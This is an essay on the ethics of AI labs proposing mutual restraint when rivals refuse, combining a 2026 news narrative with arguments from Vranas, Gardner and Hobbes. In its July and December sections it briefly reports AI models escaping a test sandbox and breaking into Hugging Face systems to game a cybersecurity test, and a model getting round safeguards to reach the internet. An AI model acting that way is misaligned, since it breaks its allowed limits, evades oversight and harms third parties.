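# Whether AI developers must still propose mutual restraint when rivals refuse

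## The question and the offers made in 2026

A handful of companies work at the frontier of artificial intelligence, building the most capable systems. During 2026 the heads of several of these companies said publicly that the frontier was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, and many of their employees added that no company could easily slow down alone. One company went further and made a conditional offer of restraint, saying it would hold back on stated terms if others did too. Restraint can mean slowing, limiting or pausing the development of the most advanced systems.

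Offers like this raise an ethical question that is older than AI. Suppose a laboratory offers to slow down if its competitors do. Some decline, others agree in principle but carry on, and a few in another country show no interest. Did the laboratory have a duty to make that offer, and does it have a duty to make another next year? A natural reply, known as the futility objection, is that nobody has a duty to seek an agreement that is out of reach. The force of this objection depends on what the laboratory is supposed to do and on what "out of reach" means.

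### Proposing restraint and practising it alone

A duty to propose mutual restraint differs from a duty to practise restraint alone, and the usual argument against slowing down alone does not apply to making the proposal. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 statement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a short version of that argument. One laboratory could pause immediately, but this "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation that the world lacks. If the new front-runner is less careful, everyone may end up less safe.

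A laboratory that proposes mutual restraint spends some staff time and risks some embarrassment, but it keeps its place in the race while it waits for an answer. Those burdens don't count against asking, though the near certainty that rivals will refuse might.

The opposite combination is also possible. Someone who thinks these systems are too dangerous to build will want the laboratory to stop whatever its rivals do, and may not much care whether it proposes mutual restraint first. The two duties overlap in one respect, since a laboratory that makes such a proposal is bluffing unless it is willing to practise restraint if the others accept.

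### What "unattainable" can mean

People who call an agreement unattainable may mean any of four things. They may mean that the other parties refuse it today, which can change. They may mean that it is unlikely, which is a forecast and could turn out wrong. They may mean that it is impossible, so that even a well-made and sustained attempt would fail. Or they may mean that somebody knows it is impossible, which adds a claim about the evidence. Only an impossible agreement is unattainable in the full sense, and "refused" and "unlikely" are better words for the first two cases.

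The choice of word matters because of the principle that ought implies can, which holds that people have a duty to do only what they are able to do. Philosophers dispute the principle, and those who accept it still have to say what "able" covers. Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, take it to mean "feasible" and then ask what makes an action feasible. Bare possibility is too weak a test. No law of logic or nature prevents a person without medical training from performing a delicate brain operation correctly, yet it would be odd to tell him that he ought to. Likelihood is also the wrong test, because a very unlikely action can still be feasible. In their example, a father is so lazy that he will almost certainly stay in bed on Saturday morning instead of going to his daughter's hockey game, though nothing stops him from going.

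Their proposal is to ask how probable success would be if the person tried. For an action that nobody performs by accident, the chance that it happens breaks into two parts:

P(does it) = P(tries) × P(succeeds, given that he tries)

Feasibility depends only on the last factor, the chance of success when someone tries. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the father tries to get to the game one Saturday in fifty and arrives 98% of the time when he tries. The chance of seeing him there is about 2%, but going is still feasible for him. Success isn't feasible for the untrained surgeon, because his chance stays near zero however hard he tries.

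This test counts against the futility objection if an agreement among AI companies is improbable mainly because nobody has seriously tried to get one. The agreement would then be improbable in the same way as the father's attendance, and that excuses no one. But Brennan and Southwood ask for a "reasonable" probability of success and give no figure, so it is unclear whether a one-in-twenty chance of a treaty would be enough. The probability also depends on what counts as trying, since ten years of patient diplomacy is more likely to succeed than a post on social media.

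How to describe a rival's refusal depends on whose ability is being tested. Each rival could slow down if it chose to, so its refusal is a matter of will, like the father's. For the laboratory making the offer, however, that refusal is a limit on what it can do, more like the surgeon's missing training. Much of the disagreement about hopeless offers comes from which of these descriptions people have in mind.

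Brennan and Southwood warn in a footnote about sentences that begin "we ought to". The speaker often means some other group, and "we" can refer to a larger or smaller group in the claim about duty than in the claim about ability. They require that the agent with the duty be the same agent whose ability one tests. On their view, corporations and governments can be such agents. It is less clear that "the AI industry" can, since no body makes decisions for it. So when a chief executive declares that we must slow down, his company's inability to slow the industry does not refute him. His company also does not acquire a duty to bring about a collective slowdown just because the companies could all slow down together. Its duties must be within its own power, such as making an offer or helping to build the means of checking one.

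Kant set a more demanding standard for being excused from a duty. In a line that Brennan and Southwood quote, he held that moral aims remain duties unless fulfilling them is "demonstrably impossible". By that standard, a strong suspicion that the other side will refuse is not enough. Anyone who claims that agreement is impossible has to show it, and parties to a negotiation rarely can.

### June: Anthropic's conditional offer

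The plainest conditional offer of the year is in Anthropic's statement of 4 June, by Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, and Jack Clark, one of its founders. Most of the statement concerns recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and build its own successor without human help. In May, Claude was already writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Favaro and Clark thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, so that social institutions and research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) could catch up.

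The offer states that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if developers had systems to verify that others around the world had really stopped or slowed, and if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

"We expect that we would" is a forecast of the company's own conduct, not a promise. It applies only if the means of verification exist and rivals use them to show that they have held back. Those means did not exist in June. Even a rival that wanted to accept could not have done so immediately, so rivals' refusal was not the only obstacle.

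Favaro and Clark acknowledged that this would be difficult. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and the parties would have to agree on what triggers a pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. Earlier arms-control regimes, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, took decades to build. Favaro and Clark still thought none of this was necessarily impossible in principle, and they undertook to work on it through research and meetings with governments and other companies.

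OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had published a different view one day earlier, so its text was not strictly a reply. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*, OpenAI held that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, and that decisions about pace "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group". This position neither accepts nor rejects a mutual slowdown, but leaves the decision to someone else. Anthropic could have read it as unwillingness to negotiate directly with another company, or as openness to restraint if someone else organized it. Those readings would call for quite different responses.

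### July: "Pacing the Frontier"

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later employees of the leading laboratories published a joint statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the signatory list from the first day, with 1,134 entries, 867 of them with names. The total soon passed 1,200. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division among the signatories.

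The signatories asked only that the United States government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down, and they offered nothing on their employers' behalf. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted willing parties to have the technical, legal and diplomatic means to reach an agreement quickly, and that they did not want a pause. The statement is therefore weak evidence that the laboratories were prepared to restrain themselves, though it does show that many senior people in them thought coordination was possible.

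The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes signatories' comments that qualify even that. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped the laboratories would design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

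OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters on 29 July that he had discussed the "need to pace" development with White House officials. OpenAI had also helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The prisoner's dilemma is a standard problem in game theory in which each of two players does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both held back. In the strict form of the game, a promise alone doesn't change this, because each player still gains by breaking it. This is one reason verification comes up repeatedly in these texts.

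### September: Amodei's plan and the replies

Amodei (2026) set out a fuller plan on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had thought that earlier calls for a pause, from 2023 onwards, made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of that time. He changed his mind because AI was now speeding up the development of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

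The plan has three steps. The first, which any company can take, is to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with "ongoing, employee-like access" who check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately and unconditionally. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, partly because of antitrust law. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps need not come strictly in that order.

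Amodei ranked possible international agreements by feasibility. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Joint testing of models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He considered a full pause unlikely any time soon, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026). Governments that would never sign a pause might sign a ban on AI-made pathogens, so a claim that agreement is unattainable is only useful if it specifies which agreement.

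The replies came within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). An hour after the essay appeared, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". At half past twelve, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". In the evening, Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct and added that "the details need working through".

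Altman's reply went further than the other two. In the text reproduced in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026), he promised that "we will do the same" on embedded evaluators, the one step Anthropic had already taken without conditions. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. In a Bloomberg story that Deccan Chronicle carried as *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he said that the shift towards safety would have downsides worth accepting. The quoted replies amount to agreement in principle on mutual limits, the part of the plan that depends on rivals, but none of them gives a specific limit or date.

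Some people also dissented openly. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, came out against the idea two days before the essay, as Parekh notes, so he was opposing the general call for a slowdown and not Amodei's particular terms. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared the companies to go ahead without the government. But none of the four leading American laboratories refused. If refusal made agreement unattainable in September, it came from elsewhere, and Berkowitz saw no comparable change of position in China.

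### Positions at the start of December

Moving from agreement in principle to specific terms was slow. Altman briefed OpenAI's staff on three pacing proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would get a "reality check" on how hard pacing is, let alone getting every frontier developer to agree on how to do it.

On 30 November both companies published again. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements. The law would require companies to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also cap the speed at which AI may improve itself, so that the process never runs entirely without people, and pace the frontier as a whole. Amodei also announced measures that Anthropic would take without asking anything of rivals in return.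 The company had delayed the pre-training of its next model, the long first stage of building one, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that it was also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety projects. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described an experiment in which Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. These measures required a real sacrifice, but they are small. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two".

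The same essay is in tension with the June offer. Amodei wrote that he continued to think stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", whereas in June his company had expected to pause temporarily if others verifiably did. The two can be reconciled, since a person may sincerely say what he would do under a condition he does not expect to be met. But "continue" suggests that he already held this view when Anthropic made the offer. His reasons also mostly concern whether a pause is desirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. Only the worry about authoritarian states bears on feasibility, and only if it includes a prediction that they would not stop. To show infeasibility by Brennan and Southwood's test, that prediction would have to hold even after a determined attempt to persuade them.

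OpenAI's text of that day, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, rests on two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in a commentary. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability. In a post quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman explained that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and as human capabilities grew. Downes thought the whole proposal was a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the safeguards requirement, which could stop a company that failed to meet it, but it is a fair complaint about the limits on intelligence, since their level is not stated.

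OpenAI could also point to its own restraint. In September it had paused the training and evaluation of its most powerful model, after an internal model got round security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and Altman and Brockman now argued for shared standards so that more cautious companies would not fall behind. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese account of TechCrunch's reporting, noted that their plan had little detail and did not mention government involvement. The omission is odd, because in June OpenAI had wanted governments to decide. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a possible basis for the thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, which is a serious defect in a measure meant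 to hold all of them to the same limit.

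## The view that no one owes an offer that cannot succeed

By December the heads of the leading American laboratories had agreed, at least in principle, that AI should advance more slowly. Many people in Washington thought the effort pointless, because they expected China to press ahead whatever American companies proposed. If they were right, it seems to follow that no laboratory owes anyone an offer of mutual restraint. The argument has six steps:

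1. A laboratory has a duty to do something only if it can do it.
2. Mutual restraint depends on rivals, and at least one essential rival will refuse, however good the offer and however long the laboratory persists.
3. So the laboratory cannot bring about mutual restraint and has no duty to do so.
4. The reason to make an offer is that it may help to bring about mutual restraint.
5. An offer that is certain to fail does not help.
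6. So the laboratory has no reason to make the offer, and therefore no duty to make it.

The first three steps depend on the principle that ought implies can, and they excuse the laboratory only from achieving restraint. Making an offer is a separate and much easier act. Anthropic did this in June by posting a statement on its website. The objector needs steps 4 to 6 to excuse the laboratory from making an offer too.

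### Ability and opportunity

*I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas 2007) gives one of the fullest defences of step 1. Vranas holds that an agent can be obliged to do something at a given time only if it has both the ability and the opportunity to do it then. Ability covers skills, physical capacities and knowledge, and opportunity means being in a situation where one can use them. He argues that anyone who has an obligation to do something has a reason to do it. Reasons for action concern things the agent might do, just as reasons for belief concern things one might believe, and what an agent might do depends on its ability and opportunity. Someone who cannot lift a truck with his bare hands therefore has no reason, and so no obligation, to lift it.

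In Vranas's chess example, even an excellent player cannot beat someone who refuses to play her, because she lacks the opportunity. A rival's refusal to negotiate would likewise take away a laboratory's opportunity to reach an agreement, however skilled its negotiators were. But Vranas also says that a player may have the ability to beat an opponent who usually beats her, since ability doesn't require that success be likely. So the laboratory is excused only if rivals refuse to negotiate at all. If they negotiate but bargain hard, the laboratory may still be able to succeed, and it keeps any obligation it had.

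The obligations Vranas has in mind depend on the facts, not on the agent's beliefs. A chief executive who is mistakenly sure that his rivals will refuse is not excused. Reluctance is no excuse either, because a person who can't bring herself to reach into a cesspool for her wallet is still, in Vranas's sense, able to do it.

A common objection to the principle is that it rewards people who make themselves unable to meet their obligations. Vranas imagines a student who went to the cinema instead of writing a paper due at nine the next morning. At three minutes to nine, she tells her professor that she can't hand one in and so has no obligation to. The professor protests that morality would then be a joke. AI companies are open to a similar charge because their own competition helped make an agreement so hard to reach.

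Vranas replies that an obligation ends when the person becomes unable to meet it, and that new obligations usually replace it. If thieves rob a debtor ten minutes before his deadline, he acquires an obligation to repay as soon as he can. To show that the old obligation ends before the deadline, Vranas describes a borrower who promised to return a friend's rare book by nine but left it in a distant country. At half past eight he gets a chance to buy the only other copy, which the friend would accept almost as gladly. He clearly has an obligation to buy it and give it to her. If the original obligation had survived, he would have to give her both copies, and evidently he doesn't.

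Vranas admits that examples like this only shift the burden of proof, but they suggest that a company gains little from the excuse. The student broke her obligation the night before, when she could still have written the paper. Likewise, a company that helped to ruin the chances of an agreement acted wrongly when it did so, and the principle doesn't cancel that wrong.

A more serious challenge is to the reason many people accept the principle. They think that moral obligations must be able to guide people, and that nobody can be guided by an obligation he cannot meet. Hughes (2018), in *Luminosity Failure, Normative Guidance and the Principle 'Ought-Implies-Can'*, denies that obligations must give guidance. He argues that people sometimes have obligations they are in no position to know about, and such obligations cannot guide them.

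In his example, Asha must give her patient morphine if the patient is in extreme pain. Suppose the pain fades by steps too small to notice. Asha can know that the pain is extreme only if it will still be extreme a moment later, because knowledge requires a margin for error. If she always knew when the pain was extreme, it would never stop being extreme. Since it does fade, there must be a moment when the pain is extreme and she is obliged to give morphine but cannot know that she is. An obligation can therefore exist without guiding anyone, so the fact that impossible obligations give no guidance doesn't prove that they don't exist.

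Hughes believes the principle is false, but here he argues only against supporting it by appeal to a need for guidance. Vranas's defence appeals to reasons for action and never mentions guidance, so Hughes's argument does not affect it. The weak point of Vranas's defence is the claim that reasons for action always concern things one can do, which he concedes may be more controversial than the principle itself.

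### The non-swimmer on the cliff

*The Wrongdoing that Gets Results* (Gardner 2004) gives grounds for thinking that an obvious reply to the futility objection is much weaker than it looks. The reply is that a laboratory may have no duty to succeed but could still have a duty to try, since it can ask a foreign rival to sign an agreement even though it cannot make the rival sign.

John Gardner, a legal philosopher, distinguished reasons to succeed from reasons to try. Suppose his mother expects him to call on her birthday, which gives him a reason to telephone her. He does what this reason requires even if he reaches her by accident while ringing somebody else. Until he reaches her, he also has a reason to try. If the line is busy, he should keep trying until it becomes clear that trying will not work, perhaps because she has gone camping in the mountains. His reason to try derives from his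 reason to succeed, and it lasts only while trying can contribute to success.

In Gardner's main example, a man who can't swim stands on a remote clifftop, without a boat or a telephone, and sees another man drowning in a stormy sea. Gardner thinks the man on the cliff has a reason to save the drowning man but no reason to try, because nothing he could attempt would succeed. If he had no reason to save him, he could walk past without guilt, and his horror at being helpless would make no sense.

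Gardner argues that the man at the edge would face a real dilemma only if jumping gave the other man some chance. Since it gives him none, the man has no reason to jump that could weigh against the danger to his own life. Someone might still read his horror as a sign that he is torn between attempting the rescue and protecting himself, but if he wavers, he may instead be unsure whether a rescue really is impossible.

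Gardner and Vranas disagree about the cliff. For Vranas, nobody has a reason to do what he cannot do, so the non-swimmer has no reason to save the drowning man. Gardner thinks he does, and takes the case to show that "ought implies can" is false of ordinary reasons. Yet Gardner's view is no help to someone who thinks the laboratory should make a hopeless offer. Steps 4 to 6 don't depend on step 1. An objector could give up the disputed principle, grant that the laboratory has a strong reason to bring about mutual restraint, and still hold that this gives it no reason to try. And because a duty is itself a kind of reason, on Gardner's account, where there is no reason to try there is no duty to try either. (Kant, as Gardner reads him, thought that a duty to try could outlast any hope of success.)

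In the telephone example, however, the reason to try disappears only when no amount of trying will succeed, which is "unattainable" in the full sense. The objector has to establish that this is true of the rival. A rival that has refused for a year may be like a busy line, in which case the laboratory should ask again.

Gardner's condition for having a reason to try may also be too strict. He holds that a reason to succeed becomes a reason to try if and only if trying will eventually succeed. If a doctor gives a dying patient a treatment that works one time in ten, and the patient dies, Gardner's condition implies that the doctor never had this kind of reason to try it, although she could sensibly have believed that she did. It seems more natural to say that the one-in-ten chance was itself a reason. If so, a small chance of agreement gives a laboratory some reason to make an offer, and only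 a zero chance removes that reason.

### Trying what one knows to be hopeless

Gardner also claimed that to try is to act because one believes the action will contribute to one's success. Someone who recognises that his action won't contribute therefore cannot be trying, whatever movements he makes. The non-swimmer might throw himself into the sea out of love for the drowning man, but if he knew the rescue was impossible, he would not be attempting it.

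If this is right, a laboratory that knows its rivals will refuse can publish the words of an offer, but it isn't trying to reach an agreement when it does. A duty to try would then require something the laboratory cannot do, and step 1 would rule out that duty directly.

In a footnote, Hughes gives an example that seems to refute Gardner, citing the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby. A man knows that he can't lift a large boulder but decides to try anyway, to prove to his friend that nobody could. This sounds like an ordinary case of trying. Gardner could answer that the man is only demonstrating something and isn't trying to lift the boulder. The disagreement is partly about the word "try", and the futility objection doesn't depend on it. Either way, the man's reason has nothing to do with lifting the boulder. Similarly, wanting to prove to legislators that its rivals would refuse an offer could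 give a laboratory a reason to make one, but not a reason to seek agreement.

A bigger difficulty is that Gardner's claim might let people escape a duty by despairing. A chief executive who persuades himself that China will never agree can no longer try, in Gardner's sense, to get an agreement. It would be strange if his pessimism also released him from the duty. Vranas's account avoids this problem, because a chess player who wrongly thinks she can't beat her opponent is still able to. Only someone who is right about the futility is excused. A company can also avoid the problem by handing the negotiations to people who still think they might work.

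### What an offer can cost

So far the objection has relied on certain refusal, which few people in 2026 could claim to know. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from a nonprofit that works on AI risk, collects official statements that point the other way. An objector who cannot prove that agreement is impossible can fall back on the costs of asking. Roughly, an offer is worth making for the sake of agreement only if

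p × V > C

where p is how much the offer raises the chance of agreement, V is the value of the agreement and C is the cost of making the offer. If p is zero, any cost at all counts decisively against the offer. If p is merely small, the cost has to be large, because an agreement that averted a catastrophe would be worth a great deal. A few weeks of staff time would not be enough.

An offer would most plausibly do serious harm by making a later agreement less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an offer raises the chance of agreement this year by one percentage point but lowers the chance of an equally good agreement afterwards by five. The laboratory should then not make the offer, even though agreement this year is possible. This version of the objection requires evidence that offers do this kind of harm, but it doesn't depend on "ought implies can".

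Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy towards China in the Biden White House, makes the fullest case for such harm. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before President Trump's 2026 summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing, he argued that the Chinese government treats talks on AI safety as a way to obtain American technology. At the only such dialogue, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts who described the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about American export controls on AI chips. If McGuire is right, eagerness for an agreement takes up attention and also invites the other side to ask for chips in exchange.

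The Carnegie Endowment (2026) shared part of this worry. In a May analysis, it recommended rejecting any deal that eased chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and called a grand bargain to end the AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". It nevertheless favoured a narrow conversation about the most extreme risks, noting that China had begun to invest more in AI safety. Its concern was about asking for too much or conceding too much in return, and a well-designed offer could avoid both.

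McGuire also argued that China would resist limits on its own AI because of how its strategists view arms control and concessions. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions to the United States contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. One could infer that Chinese leaders would take an American offer of restraint as a sign of weakness, but a conditional offer differs from the Soviet concessions in the important respect that it concedes nothing until the other side accepts.

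Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project made the opposite prediction in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then to negotiate very hard for an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland and McGuire disagree about what Chinese officials would infer from American restraint, and neither can point to a past case of AI restraint as evidence.

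McGuire concluded that an effective agreement was "unattainable" as long as China believed it could catch up and did not fear reprisal for cheating. He put the American lead at eight months and thought much tighter export controls could stretch it to eighteen or twenty-four, since Chinese firms would produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms that year. If China fell far behind, it would want limits on American systems and would have reason to keep its side of a bargain. McGuire therefore thought the way to get an agreement was to negotiate later, from a stronger position, while keeping up a narrow dialogue in the meantime.

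That is a good argument against asking for a treaty now, provided the pressure works, but it might not. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported in July that a new model from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, had beaten leading American models in blind tests of front-end coding, at roughly 40% lower cost. Results like that make it harder to convince Chinese leaders that they cannot catch up. It is also unclear what the United States would do with a two-year lead, since many of the Americans who now oppose restraint do so to keep a much smaller one.

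McGuire was writing about governments, and the drawbacks he describes apply less to a company. A company can't trade away export controls, and its offer doesn't commit the US government to anything. If its proposal annoys or amuses Chinese officials, the diplomatic damage is probably slight.

Anthropic argued against pausing alone because only careful developers would slow down, and this is the drawback that bears most directly on laboratories. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, had already made the point when the company loosened its safety policy. According to Fortune (2026), he said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors pressed ahead. That is an objection to one-sided restraint. A conditional offer is meant to prevent one-sided restraint, so the objector has to explain how making the offer could still lead to it.

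A rival might accept in bad faith. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic wanted verification partly to prevent a bad actor from using a coordinated slowdown as cover to jump ahead. For a careful laboratory, an insincere acceptance would be worse than an open refusal. The remedy is to make restraint depend on verified conduct, as Anthropic did in its June offer, although the means of verifying it did not yet exist.

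An offer may also create pressure on the company making it to go first. If a company publicly calls the race dangerous, people will soon tell it to stop racing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that, the day after Amodei's September essay, David Sacks told the laboratories to slow down themselves and stop asking for anything in return. A company that did so would face the disadvantage its conditions were meant to prevent. The pressure is real, but so far it has produced only concessions like Anthropic's short delay to its next model, and it may not have caused even that.

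### Arguments about China in 2026

Sacks, an investor who had been Trump's AI adviser and now co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, repeatedly invoked the race with China when arguing about AI regulation. Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, reported his warning in June that the United States could lose a lead of six to nine months through overregulation. In July, the day after Moonshot released its model, he wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules" if America bogged itself down, according to Axios. His most relevant argument came in August, when Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, quoted his complaint that a federal AI regulator would put the United States at a disadvantage because China "will not adopt the same constraints".

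Sacks was attacking a regulator, whose rules would bind American companies whether or not China copied them. A company that makes a conditional offer can carry on as before if China will not adopt the same constraints. If Sacks's prediction about China is true, it establishes step 2 of the futility argument, at least for any agreement that needs China. But the harm he feared comes from unconditional rules, so it doesn't show that a conditional offer is harmful.

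Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, answered that China already had some AI laws stricter than American ones, on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. He added that the United States won the Cold War while strictly regulating the manufacture and transport of nuclear material. The Chinese laws are weak evidence about restraint, because labelling rules don't make models less capable. The Cold War example is better. It shows that a country can compete under its own safety rules, but it is little evidence of whether rivals will agree to shared ones.

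Others made the argument more loosely. In June, TRT World reported that American officials and technology executives had repeatedly argued that any slowdown could give China a decisive strategic edge. By late July, Axios found that laboratories and policymakers feared the same result from a unilateral slowdown. The first claim is broader because it also covers a slowdown by both countries. If both slowed equally and each could check the other, the gap between them need not change. The broader claim is true only if China would refuse or cheat, which is the point in dispute.

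President Trump objected on other grounds. ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) carried his response the day after Amodei's September essay. He said the United States was ahead of China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted that AI needed some guardrails but worried about losing the American edge. Neither man argued that China would refuse a mutual slowdown. Trump's remark suggests that he might not want one even if China agreed. Washington might therefore refuse too, and Chinese officials could use the futility objection to excuse themselves from making it an offer. If both governments reason this way, each government's prediction of refusal helps make the other's come true.

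In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, described a "collective fatalism" in the industry that has little to do with China, the belief that if a technology can be invented, somebody eventually will invent it. He thought this made an indefinite pause impractical, but that pacing might still slow development enough for safety measures to catch up. Fatalism is compatible with pacing, since at most it implies that permanent prevention is unattainable. Even if somebody is bound to build a dangerous system eventually, it may matter a great deal whether that happens in two years or in ten.

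Amodei's September plan already allowed for some of these doubts. It included coordination with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible", and its earlier steps did not need China's consent. Someone convinced that Beijing would refuse could still think that an American lab should propose common standards to other American labs. China's refusal would matter to that proposal only if it led the American labs to refuse as well.

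### What follows if the objection is sound

If step 2 is true of some agreement, and nothing a laboratory could do would bring that agreement about, then the laboratory has no reason to propose it in order to secure it. This matters because securing an agreement is the main reason people give for proposing one. The cost version supports a similar conclusion, with less certainty, when an offer would hurt the chances of a later agreement more than it would help the chances of one now.

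Step 4, however, assumes that the hope of agreement is the only reason to make an offer, and nothing in Vranas or Gardner supports that. Gardner expressly allowed for reasons to act that don't depend on success, such as the non-swimmer's wish to show his devotion to the drowning man. He denied only that such a reason could make it rational to attempt what one knows to be impossible. A laboratory might have other reasons to make an offer it expects rivals to refuse, including the offer's effect on third parties. The futility objection doesn't rule out these reasons, but whether any of them is strong enough to amount to a duty needs separate argument.

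On Gardner's view, the laboratory also keeps its reason to succeed in securing mutual restraint. In his example, he reaches his mother by pressing the wrong button, and so does what he had reason to do without trying. A laboratory that was right to stop proposing restraint would therefore still have reason to accept if a rival unexpectedly proposed it.

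## The view that refusal by others is no excuse

A laboratory that has stopped proposing restraint, but would accept a rival's proposal, may be facing a rival in the same position. Each would agree if the other asked, but neither asks because each expects a refusal, so both keep racing. People who think that refusal is no excuse have cases like this in mind. Gardner's man on the cliff can't swim, whatever anyone says to him, but a rival who refuses to slow down could do it, and people sometimes change their minds because somebody asks.

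On this view, a laboratory must still want an agreement on mutual restraint and work for one when its rivals refuse. Hardly anyone who holds it thinks that a laboratory must stop while its rivals race.

### Hobbes on seeking peace

In *Leviathan*, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked what people should do when they have no government and good reason to fear one another. Attacking first is then often the best defence, so everyone lives in danger, including those who would happily leave others alone. Hobbes thought that kings were always in this condition towards each other, with guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. Companies that speed up because they fear a rival will overtake them are in a milder version of this condition.

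Hobbes's basic rule is that a man ought to "endeavour peace, as far as he has hope of obtaining it". When he cannot obtain it, he may use every advantage of war. Hobbes derives from this a second law, that a man should be willing, "when others are so too", to give up his liberty to do whatever he likes, and to keep only as much liberty against others as he would allow them against himself. If the others won't give theirs up, he has no reason to do so either, since he would only make himself their prey. Anthropic's June offer has the same form, in that the company would restrain itself only if others did too.

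Hobbes then argues that these laws always bind *in foro interno*, or in conscience, so people must always want everyone to keep them. They bind outward conduct only when a person can keep them safely. Someone who keeps all his promises where nobody else does brings about "his own certain ruin". But someone who has enough security that others will keep the laws, and still breaks them, is seeking war.

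Hobbes thinks the laws of nature are easy to keep because they demand only endeavour. But the endeavour must be "unfeigned and constant", and a person whose act conforms to a law still breaks it if his purpose was against it. A laboratory that published a generous offer while hoping that rivals would turn it down would therefore break the law to seek peace. The word "constant" also counts against making one offer and then falling silent.

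A defender of the futility objection can still point to the words "as far as he has hope". If the hope goes, the duty to look for peace seems to go with it, and only the desire remains. On that reading, Hobbes accepts the objection only if the rival is certain to refuse for ever. He doesn't say how much hope is enough. He also lets people without a government judge whether their own fears are justified, which makes it easy for a nervous chief executive to excuse himself. His definition of war gives some protection against this. He compares war to foul weather, which lies in a tendency to rain over many days and not in "a shower or two". A single refusal is like one shower, so a laboratory would need to know its rival's settled disposition before concluding that peace is hopeless.

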